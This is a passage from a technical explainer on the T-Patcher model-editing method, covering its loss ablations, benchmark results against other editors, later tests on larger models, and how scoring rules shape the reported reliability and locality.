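The untrained patch fires on all four queries. After training, it fires on the mistake and the close paraphrase, and ReLU makes it output exactly zero on the unrelated question. It falls just short of firing on the looser paraphrase.

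A bias of −2.5 would have handled all four queries correctly, with pre-activations of 2.5, 2.3, 0.38 and −0.5, but the total loss is lower at −3. If (2, 1) is the only stored query, moving the bias from −3 to −2.5 raises the first memory loss from 0.37 to 0.61, which adds about 2.4 to the total at a weight of 10. The activation loss falls by only 0.05, and the edit loss can fall little further if the mistake is already fixed. A memory loss with a cut-off at zero would be the same for both biases, because the unrelated question's pre-activation is negative either way.

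The patch is trained without paraphrases, and no term in the loss rewards it for firing on them. It can help with a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's query happens to fall on the same side of the boundary as the mistake's query.

The boundary is a straight line rather than a circle around the mistake, so distance from the mistake alone doesn't determine whether the patch fires. The query (6, 0) is farther from (3, 4) than the looser paraphrase is, but it would fire the patch with an activation of 0.6. In real models, a normalisation step limits this problem by keeping most queries at a similar length. Among queries of equal length, a smaller angle to the key always means a higher activation.

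A real patch would also rely less on its bias. Adam changes each parameter by about 0.01 per step, so the bias takes around 300 steps to go from 0 to −3. The key's 768 entries all change at once, so if the query's entries have a typical size of 0.5, a single step can change the dot product by almost 4. Most of the separation between the mistake and other queries therefore has to come from the key, which can turn away from directions that many queries share.

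### What happens without the memory losses

Huang and colleagues tested three alternatives to the full training loss. One removed both memory losses, one removed only the second, and one replaced both with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This penalty compares the model's outputs on stored examples before and after the edit. They ran each version on 20 separate streams of edits per task. The unedited model made an average of about 63 mistakes per stream in fact-checking and 139 in question answering.

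In the table, "edits kept" is the share of corrected inputs that the model still answers correctly at the end of the stream. The last two columns give the edited model's accuracy on training and test examples as a fraction of its accuracy before editing.

| Version | Reliability | Generality | Edits kept | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fact-checking (FEVER)** | | | | | |
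| Full T-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| No second memory loss | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| KL penalty instead | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| No memory losses | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.737 | 0.844 |
| **Question answering (zsRE)** | | | | | |
| Full T-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| No second memory loss | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
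| KL penalty instead | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.481 | 0.710 |
| No memory losses | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0.154 |

Without the two memory losses, editing reduces the question-answering model's accuracy on the sampled training questions from 56.6% to about 4%, a retained fraction of 0.069. Generality rises from 0.82 to 0.94, probably because a patch that fires on almost everything also fires on paraphrases. In fact-checking, patches trained without the memory losses had an average absolute activation of 15.7 on the mistakes of earlier edits, instead of roughly zero.

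WISE has a milder version of the same trade-off. When Wang and colleagues removed its routing loss and made 1,000 edits to Llama-2 7B on zsRE, generality rose from 0.72 to 0.79 and reliability from 0.77 to 0.84, but locality fell from 1.00 to 0.72. Both methods gain locality by restricting which inputs an edit applies to, and this excludes some paraphrases.

The KL penalty works almost as well as the memory losses in fact-checking but much worse in question answering. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weak activation. The penalty tends to switch patches off altogether, and in question answering the average activation on a patch's own mistake was only 1.12, against 6.78 with the memory losses. Batch size may also contribute. Computing the KL penalty requires running stored text through both the old and the new model, so GPU memory limits each step to a small batch of examples. The memory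 losses only require multiplying stored vectors by the key, so every step can check the patch against the entire memory set. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how well a KL penalty would do with equally broad coverage.

Most of the benefit comes from the first memory loss. Without the second, generality is unchanged and the model keeps more than 98% of its accuracy, but reliability falls to 0.95 on both tasks, so one edit in 20 fails. This fits the algebra above, since the second loss mainly keeps the activation high on the patch's own mistake. The small drops in retained accuracy are probably real. In question answering, retained training accuracy falls from 0.997 to 0.991, while the full method's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across the 20 streams.

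Even with all four losses, a patch's activation on random test examples still averages 0.05 to 0.10. These averages could arise without any patch firing in the ordinary sense, since GELU outputs about −0.05 at a pre-activation of −2 and −0.10 at −1.5. Many unrelated queries may have pre-activations somewhat above −3, as one would expect from a loss with no hard threshold. An activation this small rarely matters from one patch, but activations from thousands of patches could add up.

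### Choosing the memory set

T-Patcher doesn't need a very large memory set. When Huang and colleagues reduced it from 40,000 examples to 5,000 in question answering, reliability, edits kept and retained accuracy dropped slightly, and generality rose slightly. Generality may have risen partly because a smaller set contains fewer queries that resemble the mistake, so the patch can fire on a slightly wider range of queries. A smaller set also makes the memory losses less selective if they still average over the worst 1,000 queries. With one query per example, those are the worst 2.5% of 40,000 queries but the worst 20% of 5,000.

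Updating the memory set mainly helps preserve earlier edits. When Huang and colleagues held the set fixed in the question-answering streams, the share of edits kept fell from 0.99 to 0.97, while reliability and generality stayed the same and retained accuracy rose very slightly. In fact-checking, the fixed set made almost no difference. The drop in question answering probably occurred because a fixed set contains no queries from recent edits, so nothing directly stops a new patch from firing on a question that an older patch has already corrected.

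Training with the memory set can only keep a patch from firing on inputs that resemble the ones in the set. In the original experiments, Huang and colleagues took the stored queries and the examples for measuring training accuracy from the same training data, though they kept the two samples separate. A score of 0.997 on those examples is good evidence that patches don't fire on unseen questions of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't fire in a chatbot whose users might ask for a poem or a piece of code.

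The examples used to train a patch also affect where it fires. In *MPN*, Si, Zhang and Zhang (2024) kept T-Patcher's design but trained each patch on an English example and its translation into another language. They tested this on 722 claims that a multilingual version of BERT got wrong in all six languages they tried. Patches trained only on English corrected 6% of the Chinese translations, while patches trained with translations corrected 99%. With either kind of patch, accuracy on unrelated English test claims was about 77%, the same as before editing. However, Si and colleagues drew the unrelated examples for the memory loss from both the training and test sets, then used the test set to measure locality. Some patches may therefore have learned not to fire on the same claims later used to test them, which would make their locality look better than it is.

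## How well did it work in the original experiments?

Huang and colleagues presented T-Patcher at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2023 as the best method so far for sequential editing. They compared it with seven other editors on two tasks. T-Patcher fixed almost every mistake, and the models kept almost all of their accuracy. These results were strong for 2023, but they come from two small models and fairly easy tests.

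### The models, the mistakes and the paraphrases

Huang and colleagues trained BERT base to judge FEVER claims and BART base to answer zsRE questions, with the settings that De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) used in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*.

To collect real mistakes, Huang and colleagues held back part of the training data as two edit sets, one of 10,496 claims and one of 5,317 questions. The trained models got 88.3% of the claims and 47.9% of the questions right. The researchers split each edit set at random into 20 streams and started each stream from the unedited model. That model gets about 63 wrong in a stream of about 525 claims, and about 139 wrong in a stream of about 266 questions.

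Real mistakes are a harder test than the invented ones in earlier work. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues took the new answer from the model's own runner-up answers, so an edit only had to raise the probability of an answer that was already likely. When a model gets a real question wrong, it may give the true answer a very low probability. In their FEVER tests, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) chose the target label at random, so in about half the edits it was the label the model already gave.

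Huang and colleagues measured generality using De Cao and colleagues' paraphrases. These come from back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into German and back into English. In one example, "Nepal borders France" becomes "Nepal is bordered by France".

De Cao and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if their model gave it the same answer as the original sentence. If the model is wrong about a claim, it is therefore also wrong about the paraphrases, so the score before editing should be close to zero and almost all of the generality score is a gain from editing. But the filter may also raise the score, because it removes the rewordings that the model treats differently from the original, and a correction is probably least likely to carry over to those. Bad translations lower the score. De Cao and colleagues' editor scored 92% on paraphrases written by people and 87% on the generated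 ones, and they suspect that some of the generated ones are clumsy or change the meaning.

### The five metrics

Suppose a stream leads to $T$ edits. Let $x_t$ be the input at the $t$-th edit, $y_t$ its correct answer, and $f_t$ the model just after that edit, so $f_0$ is the unedited model and $f_T$ is the final one. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

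- Success rate measures reliability. It is the share of edited inputs that the model gets right immediately after the edit:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_t(x_t) = y_t].$$

- Generalisation rate measures generality. It is the same share for the $N_t$ paraphrases $x_{t,1}, x_{t,2}, \dots$ of each edited input:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \mathbf{1}[f_t(x_{t,i}) = y_t].$$

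- Edit retention ("edits kept" in the tables) is the share of edited inputs that the final model still gets right:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_T(x_t) = y_t].$$

- Training retention ("training accuracy kept") compares the final model with the unedited one on a sample of 10,000 training examples:

$$\frac{\text{number of examples } f_T \text{ gets right}}{\text{number of examples } f_0 \text{ gets right}}.$$

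- Test retention ("test accuracy kept") is the same ratio on test data, which consists of 10,444 claims or 24,051 questions.

The last two measure locality. Edit retention measures both reliability and locality, because a later edit can undo an earlier one.

### The results

Four of the seven methods compared with T-Patcher are forms of fine-tuning that train either the last layer or all layers, with or without a KL penalty. KE (De Cao and colleagues) and MEND (Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) are meta-learning editors, which use a second network to compute edits. SERA is a memory-based editor.

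| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Edits kept | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fact-checking (FEVER)** | | | | | |
| T-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer, KL | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
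| Fine-tuning, all layers, KL | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.998 | 1.011 |
| MEND | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.349 | 0.652 |
| KE | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.486 | 0.650 |
| SERA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| **Question answering (zsRE)** | | | | | |
| T-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.865 | 0.910 |
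| Fine-tuning, last layer, KL | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.923 | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, KL | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.889 | 0.925 |
| MEND | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KE | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SERA | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.906 | 0.901 |

A reliability of 1.00 is easy to reach here, because the fine-tuning editors keep training until the mistake is gone. T-Patcher's reliability in question answering is 0.9987 before rounding, which means about three or four failed edits across all 20 streams.

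The editors differ much more in how many corrections survive to the end of the stream. Out of every 139 corrected answers in question answering, fine-tuning all layers with the KL penalty keeps about 54, and T-Patcher keeps about 138. The standard deviation across the 20 streams was 0.06 for this form of fine-tuning and 0.01 for T-Patcher, so the gap has little to do with which mistakes a stream happened to contain. (All the streams for a task start from the same trained model, so these figures don't cover the variation between models.)

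On FEVER, the same form of fine-tuning preserved accuracy about as well as T-Patcher did, but it lost half of its corrections. This difference would not have shown up in overall accuracy alone.

### Why KE and MEND collapsed

KE and MEND had both done well on single edits. De Cao and colleagues reported that KE succeeded on 98.8% of edits in fact-checking and 94.65% in question answering. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) tested both editors on BERT base and BART base with the same two datasets, and every score was 0.95 or higher. But in the sequential test, both editors stopped producing valid edits after the first few.

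Huang and colleagues blame the way these editors are trained, in which the second network learns which weight changes work on the initial model $f_0$. The first edit changes the weights, so the second applies to a model that wasn't used in training, and each further edit moves the model further from $f_0$. The sequential setting probably makes this worse, because a damaged model triggers more edits, which damage it further. Retraining the second network after every edit would help, but takes hours each time. De Cao and colleagues needed about one day to train KE for fact-checking and three days for question answering, on four GPUs.

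On FEVER, the broken models' test retention of 0.65 corresponds to an accuracy of about 50%, no better than chance. I think their success rates were near zero because they had got stuck on one label. Every remaining mistake would then need the other label, which the editor could no longer produce. In question answering, the final models got almost nothing right.

An earlier experiment with MEND supports Huang and colleagues' explanation. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) applied 125 edits to BART base at once, computing each change from the original weights and adding the changes together. Success fell from 0.98 to 0.67, so the edits interfered with one another, but the model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. A similar number of edits made one after another destroyed the model. The comparison is imperfect because Mitchell and colleagues had trained MEND to make 125 edits at once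 and used invented answers.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*. They give the same explanation and report that editors of this type tend to fail after about 100 edits. Their own editor, RLEdit, trains the second network on whole sequences of edits, so it learns to work on weights that earlier edits have changed. It still worked after more than 20,000 edits. RLEdit also penalises large changes and rechecks recent edits during training, so training on sequences may not be the only reason for the improvement. *UltraEdit* (2025) likewise notes that the second network stays fixed while the edited model keeps changing, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) says RLEdit eases the problem.

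T-Patcher avoids the problem because it trains each patch from scratch on the current model instead of training an editor in advance. It did outperform KE and MEND in 2023, but those editors were built for single edits, so the result doesn't show that meta-learning can't handle sequences of edits.

### SERA had better generality

Corrections made with SERA, a competing method, carried over to 89% of paraphrases in fact-checking and 90% in question answering, compared with 82% on both tasks for T-Patcher.

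Huang and colleagues built SERA by simplifying SERAC, an editor that Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022). SERAC stores every correction in a list. When an input arrives, a classifier estimates whether any stored correction applies to it. If the best match scores at least 0.5, a second model reads that correction and the input together and writes the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. Huang and colleagues tried BART base as the second model but had trouble getting it to reproduce the stored answer, so SERA omits the second model and returns the stored answer directly.

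This probably didn't hurt SERA in these tests, since a paraphrase always has the same answer as the edited input. It would hurt on a question such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" A correction about the UK's prime minister should help to answer that question, but the answer is not "Boris Johnson". The SERA results are therefore weak evidence of how the full SERAC would do on harder questions.

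SERA's corrections generalized, but its accuracy on other inputs dropped. Test accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 70% in fact-checking and from 23.1% to about 21% in question answering, presumably because the classifier matched unrelated inputs to stored corrections. Unlike T-Patcher, SERA also needs training data and a training phase before the first edit.

I'm wary of calling T-Patcher the better editor on this evidence, because the published comparison covers only one setting of SERA's threshold. A stricter threshold would lower SERA's generality and raise its locality. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) showed how much a threshold can matter with an even simpler editor. It stores the average final-layer hidden vector for an edited input and returns the stored answer whenever a new input's vector is within a threshold distance. With a well-chosen threshold, it succeeded on 96% of single edits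 on FEVER and over 99% on zsRE, with almost no loss of accuracy. Halving the threshold cut success to 70% on both tasks, and doubling it lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 percentage points.

### What the locality scores can miss

The retention scores are ratios of accuracy after editing to accuracy before it, which is low in question answering. The unedited model gets only 23.1% of the test questions right, or about 5,560 out of 24,051. T-Patcher's score of 0.996 means that the edited models get about 22 fewer right on average. That is a very small loss, but the score doesn't cover the other 77% of answers, which were wrong to begin with, so an edit can replace one wrong answer with another without changing the score.

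Gains and losses can also cancel out in the test retention score. One fine-tuning editor has a test retention of 1.011, so its models were slightly more accurate after the edits than before. *Improving Sequential Model Editing with Fact Retrieval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) also reports scores above 1 in its own tests, and explains that edits sometimes correct other mistakes by accident.

Accuracy alone can miss many of the changes an edit causes. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of BART to make a single edit, about 32% of the model's other predictions changed, but its accuracy fell by only 4.5% relative to the original. They argue that a deployed model should keep all its other predictions, since its owners may have analysed and tested them thoroughly.

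T-Patcher almost certainly changes far fewer predictions than this, because its patches barely activate on random test questions. But the locality result is strong indirect evidence, since Huang and colleagues didn't report how many predictions changed.

Most of the test questions also have little to do with the edits. An edit can break the model's answer to a closely related question, as in an example from Han and colleagues. After T-Patcher corrected a model's answer about which team the footballer Kylian Mbappé plays for, the model answered "Paris" when asked which country he plays in, a question it had got right before. We can't tell from one example how common such errors are, and a random sample of test questions would include few so closely related to an edit.

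### What the generality scores leave out

The 2023 experiments tested generality only with paraphrases. Mitchell and colleagues (2022) describe rephrasings in zsRE as a "relatively basic" test and built a harder version that adds questions whose answers follow from the edit. After a correction about the UK's prime minister, for instance, the model should reject the claim that Theresa May holds the office. The 2023 experiments didn't test whether T-Patcher can do this.

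The results also don't show whether the paraphrases stay corrected after later edits. Huang and colleagues tested them right after each edit, but not again at the end of the stream. Since nearly all the edited inputs stayed correct, most of the paraphrases probably did too. Han and colleagues define generality by the final model, but their figures for T-Patcher match the original ones to the last digit. The figures appear to be copied, so they aren't evidence that the corrections last or an independent replication.

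### Small models, short streams

Both models had fewer than 150 million weights, which was small even for the time. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) had already edited models with up to 11 billion weights and found that success on small models did not reliably predict success on large ones. KE scored 0.95 on BERT base and 0.98 on BART base, but no higher than 0.04 on any of the four models with 2.7 to 11 billion weights.

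T-Patcher works differently from KE, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way. But the streams were also short, with about 60 to 140 mistakes each. When Huang and colleagues ran the whole question-answering edit set as one long stream, T-Patcher preserved noticeably less of the model's accuracy than on the short ones.

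## Do its reliability and locality hold on larger and newer models?

Four papers from 2023 to 2025 tested T-Patcher on models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, at least ten times as many as the BERT and BART models in the original experiments. T-Patcher still corrected most of the edited inputs. Of the 27 reliability scores in the papers' main tests, 25 are 80% or higher, but only five exceed 95%. Huang and colleagues measured more than 99% on both of their original tasks. Locality varies much more, from almost no change on unrelated inputs in some tests to changed answers on more than 90% of them in one test.

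Most of these tests check one edit at a time, so they are easier than the original tests in that respect. But many of the edits are harder to make, because they insert false facts to which the model initially assigns a very low probability.

### T5-XL and GPT-J

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested T-Patcher on GPT-J and on T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter Google model with an encoder and a decoder, like BART. Their locality score is the percentage of unrelated prompts on which the model's answer stays the same after an edit.

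| Model and dataset | Reliability | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-XL, zsRE | 30.52 | 77.10 |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 80.26 | 85.09 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 97.12 | 96.24 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 100.00 | 8.37 |

Yao and colleagues explain T-Patcher's poor results on T5-XL by noting that it adds its neurons to the decoder's last layer, so the encoder, which reads the question, may still hold the old fact.

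I don't find this convincing. BART also has an encoder, and T-Patcher corrected nearly all of its zsRE mistakes. A patch in the last layer can work even if the encoder keeps the old fact, because it only has to outweigh the old answer in the final vector. On CounterFact, it did so for 80% of the edits to the same T5-XL model.

The training settings seem a more likely cause. Yao and colleagues trained the T5-XL patches with the default settings for BART base, a model about 20 times smaller, and a starting value that dominates BART's last layer may be the wrong size for T5-XL's. The locality score also suggests that training went wrong. The patches changed 23% of the answers to unrelated questions, so they were active, but they often failed to produce the right answer to the questions they were meant to correct. Yao and colleagues report no runs with other settings, so this explanation remains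 a guess.

With GPT-J, T-Patcher did very well on zsRE, but on CounterFact a single edit typically changed the model's answers to about 92% of the unrelated prompts.

The two datasets use very different prompts to test locality. For zsRE, Yao and colleagues took unrelated questions from another dataset, Natural Questions. CounterFact's prompts keep the edit's relation but use a similar subject. For example, one edit changes the language of the film *Goodfellas* to Tamil, and a matching locality prompt is "The language of Titanic is". If the patch also activates on that prompt, the model will probably say that *Titanic* is in Tamil.

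Yao and colleagues also ran three finer locality tests on GPT-J, all with CounterFact edits:

- Other attributes (91.51): after an edit that turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a soccer player, the model must give the same answer as before about which country he represents.
- Distracting neighbour (17.56): the edited statement comes right before an unrelated prompt, as in "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by".
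- Other tasks (75.03): after 100 successive edits, the model answers two-choice questions about everyday physics from a dataset called PIQA, where guessing would score 50%.

The PIQA result suggests that the model kept its general skills after editing. Yao and colleagues don't list the unedited model's score, but two other editing methods that leave the original weights unchanged scored within half a point of T-Patcher.

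Surprisingly, the patches left 91.5% of the answers about the edited subject unchanged but only 8.4% of the answers about similar subjects. They seem to respond more to a prompt's form than to its subject. The question about Hill's country mentions the edited subject, but it is worded differently and needs a different kind of answer. The *Titanic* prompt has a new subject, but it ends just as the edit does and also needs the name of a language. The query at the end of a prompt has to help predict the next word, so prompts that need the same kind of word may well produce similar queries in the last layer.

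T-Patcher scored higher on the distracting-neighbour test than on the plain CounterFact test (17.56 against 8.37), even though the distracting-neighbour test should be harder. One possible reason is that, after the statement that Windows 98 was a product of IBM, the unedited model may already answer "IBM" to the next prompt, so a patch that pushes it towards the same answer changes nothing. The distracting-neighbour test also uses only 804 CounterFact examples, so the two scores don't cover the same prompts.

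### Qwen3 and Llama 3.1

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison in the paper that introduced their own editor, IBKE, testing T-Patcher on two older models and two recent ones. Their locality test is more lenient than Yao and colleagues' test, because it only requires the old answer to stay among the model's five most likely answers. They report no locality score for MQuAKE.

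| Model | UniEdit: reliability | UniEdit: locality | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: locality | zsRE: reliability | zsRE: locality | MQuAKE: reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 90.61 | 87.97 | 99.00 | 88.21 | 94.42 | 98.35 | 97.95 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 90.81 | 89.42 | 89.87 | 87.83 | 93.16 | 94.26 | 89.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.84 | 93.67 | 95.14 | 62.73 | 88.92 | 99.04 | 91.47 |
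| Qwen3-8B | 87.60 | 92.69 | 88.86 | 79.78 | 88.69 | 94.74 | 85.79 |

T-Patcher was somewhat less reliable on the newer models. On all four datasets, Qwen3-1.7B scored below GPT2-XL and Qwen3-8B scored below GPT-J, by 1 to 6.5 points. The models in each pair are similar in size, and Chen and colleagues ran both at the same numerical precision, so size and precision probably don't explain much of the difference. The cause might be Qwen3's gated feed-forward layers or any other change between the two generations of models.

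On CounterFact and MQuAKE, reliability was 6 to 9 points lower on the larger model of each family, while on zsRE and UniEdit it barely changed or rose slightly. However, Chen and colleagues ran both larger models in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and both smaller ones in full precision. The coarser arithmetic could have hurt the training of the patches, so these results don't show that size itself lowers reliability.

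Locality shows no clear trend from older to newer models. The Qwen3 models did better than the older pair on UniEdit and worse on CounterFact. But all four models had lower locality on CounterFact than on zsRE. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, scored 63% on CounterFact and 99% on zsRE. Yao and colleagues found a much stronger version of this pattern on GPT-J. A high locality score on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that a patch will leave the answers to closely related prompts unchanged.

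The weakest result on a recent model comes from the original UniEdit tests, in which Chen and colleagues also edited Llama-3.1 8B. UniEdit's locality prompts often share something with the edit. For instance, after an edit to the posthumous name of Dou Rong, a Chinese minister, one prompt is about who his sibling was.

| Model | Unedited score on the edits | Reliability | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
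| GPT2-XL | 29.69 | 82.28 | 97.27 |
| GPT-J | 35.34 | 91.24 | 93.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.68 | 73.03 | 83.27 |

The unedited scores are well above zero because each answer earns partial credit for every token the model already gets right. Llama-3.1 had the highest score of the three models before editing and the lowest after, so T-Patcher removed only about half of its token errors, compared with about 86% of GPT-J's. Locality was also lowest on Llama-3.1.

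Gated layers alone probably don't account for this, since T-Patcher reached 88% reliability on Qwen3-8B, which also has them. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training steps for all three models, and Llama-3.1 may have needed different settings.

UniEdit's long answers, many of which list alternative names in brackets as in the Cepheus example, may also lower the scores on every model. If Chen and colleagues kept the original cap of five patches per edit, some answers would have had more wrong tokens than patches.

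GPT2-XL and GPT-J appear in both sets of UniEdit tests, which gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary. For GPT2-XL, reliability was 82% in the first paper and 91% in the second, while locality was 97% and then 88%. The unedited model's score on the edits also differed, at 30% and then 20%, so the two tests can't have been identical. Because scores varied this much when the same group ran both tests, a gap of less than about ten points between papers from different groups means very little.

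### Models that take images

Pan and colleagues tested T-Patcher on two models that take both images and text, BLIP2-OPT (3.8 billion weights) and MiniGPT-4 (7.3 billion). Each edit corrected either an image caption or an answer to a question about an image. One locality test used ordinary text questions, and the other used unrelated questions about images.

| Model and task | Reliability | Locality, text | Locality, images |
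| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP2-OPT, questions | 85.6 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| BLIP2-OPT, captions | 85.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, questions | 83.0 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, captions | 83.8 | 93.9 | 83.6 |

Reliability averaged 84.5% and locality 87.2%. The unedited models scored zero on every edit, so the reliability comes entirely from editing.

These results may not apply to the original design, though. Huang and colleagues added neurons only to the last layer, whereas Pan and colleagues describe T-Patcher as adding them to the last several layers. Patches in earlier layers can affect other positions in the text, which could lower locality, but Pan and colleagues don't compare the two versions.

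### How scoring changes the results

A reliability score depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the right answer has three tokens. The edited model, given the correct earlier tokens at each step, ranks the right token third at the first position and first at the other two. The same edit could then receive any of these scores:

| Scoring rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Each token is among the five likeliest (top-5 token hits) | 100% |
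| Each token is the likeliest (top-1 token hits) | 67% |
| Every token is the likeliest (exact match) | 0% |

All three rules use teacher forcing here, so none of them shows what the model would write after its wrong first token.

One of the UniEdit examples shows how teacher forcing could affect T-Patcher's score. The edit says that Max Beckmann made a certain drawing, and the full answer includes his longer name, Max Carl Friedrich Beckmann. After this edit, GPT2-XL kept repeating "Carl Friedrich". Under teacher forcing, it could still get credit for "Carl" and "Friedrich" where they belong in the answer, although a reader would see a wrong answer from the first word.

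The scoring rule also affects measured locality. Before another edit, GPT2-XL completed "A subclass of structured programming is" with "called functional programming". After T-Patcher edited the model to store the fact that the language PL/Lua follows procedural programming, the completion became "procedural programming". The new answer happens to be correct, but the edit wasn't supposed to affect that prompt. It would fail under Yao and colleagues' rule because the answer changed, but it could pass under the top-5 rule if the tokens of the old answer were still among the five most likely.

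*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect on other editors by scoring three recent ones on Llama-3 8B in several ways. The table gives their reliability with teacher forcing, with freely written answers that had to match exactly, and with another language model as the judge.

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free writing, exact match | Language-model judge |
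| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 |

Without teacher forcing, the editors' scores fell by 18 to 31 points. The gap between editors also depends on the scoring rule. AlphaEdit leads RLEdit by less than 3 points under teacher forcing, but by more than 25 when the judge scores the answers. Exact match is also flawed because it rejects a correct answer that is worded slightly differently.

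Gu and colleagues then gave the edited models a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options. The models often failed to choose the new answer, even though they had scored well on the usual tests. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and take it as evidence that the edit changed what the model writes without replacing the old fact.

Neither they nor *The Mirage of Model Editing* tested T-Patcher, so how far its scores would drop is unknown. None of the four papers with T-Patcher results says that the edited model had to write its answers unaided, and it is reasonable to expect lower scores if it had to.

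T-Patcher would probably do badly on the multiple-choice test. A patch is trained to raise the probability of the new answer's tokens after one particular prompt, which doesn't help the model pick the letter of an option after a different prompt. This weakness matters if the model has to reason with the corrected fact, but much less if a company only wants to stop its chatbot from giving one wrong answer.

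### Opposite results on the same model and dataset

The results for GPT-J on CounterFact disagree so strongly that they could almost describe two different methods:

| | Yao and colleagues (2023) | Chen and colleagues (December 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 100.00 | 89.87 |
| Generality | 83.98 | 31.92 |
| Locality | 8.37 | 87.83 |
| Reliability rule | top answer is the new one | top-1 token hits |
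| Generality rule | top answer is the new one | top-5 token hits |
| Locality rule | top answer is unchanged | old answer is still in the top five |
| Memory set | not stated | not stated |
| Numerical precision | not stated | 16-bit |

Different scoring could explain much of the gap in locality. If a patch fires on an unrelated prompt and pushes the old answer from first place to second, Yao and colleagues count that as a failure, while Chen and colleagues count it as a success.

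But the difference in scoring rules can't explain the gap in generality. The top-5 rule is the easier one, so under the stricter rule Chen and colleagues' score of 32% could only stay the same or fall, and a fall would widen the gap. The reliability rules are nearly equivalent for CounterFact's short answers, yet the reliability scores still differ by ten points. So the patches were almost certainly different, unless the two groups used very different test prompts.

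Different prompts are an unlikely explanation, because ROME's scores with GPT-J on CounterFact differ by less than 3 points between the two papers on all three measures. Plain fine-tuning shows the same reversal as T-Patcher. Its locality was 1% in the first paper and 92% in the second, while its generality fell from 98% to 63%. This points to the training settings, since fine-tuning and T-Patcher both adjust weights step by step on the edited example, and their side effects depend heavily on how long and how strongly they train.

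The pattern in the 2023 results also resembles what Huang and colleagues found when they removed the memory losses from T-Patcher. They too got high reliability and generality but very poor locality. Yao and colleagues could have got the same effect without removing these losses. For example, a memory set of questions might teach a patch to ignore other questions but not CounterFact's unfinished statements. This would fit the high locality on zsRE and on the questions about other attributes, but it is speculation while the memory set's contents are unknown.

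The patches in the 2025 tests seem to have the opposite problem. They left the model's output unchanged on most neighbouring prompts, but they failed to correct it on two-thirds of the paraphrases and one in ten of the edits themselves. Training for too few steps or giving the memory losses too much weight could cause this.

The published settings don't explain why the two groups' results differ. In the UniEdit paper, Chen and colleagues say their settings follow those of Yao and colleagues, and their December paper credits EasyEdit, where Yao and colleagues released their code, so the two groups' listed settings may be similar. The difference could come from something neither group lists, such as the memory set or the loss weights, or from the code itself, since Yao and colleagues rewrote some editors to work on both of their models.

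The disagreement shows that T-Patcher's locality on a given model is not a fixed property of the method, and that one published score is a poor guide to what another engineer will get. On this dataset, the 2023 patches had perfect reliability and the 2025 patches had good locality, but neither group achieved both. The results don't show whether better tuning could. To find out, someone would have to vary the training steps, the memory set and the loss weights one at a time on GPT-J, and score every version by the same rules.

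## How far does a correction reach beyond the edited input?

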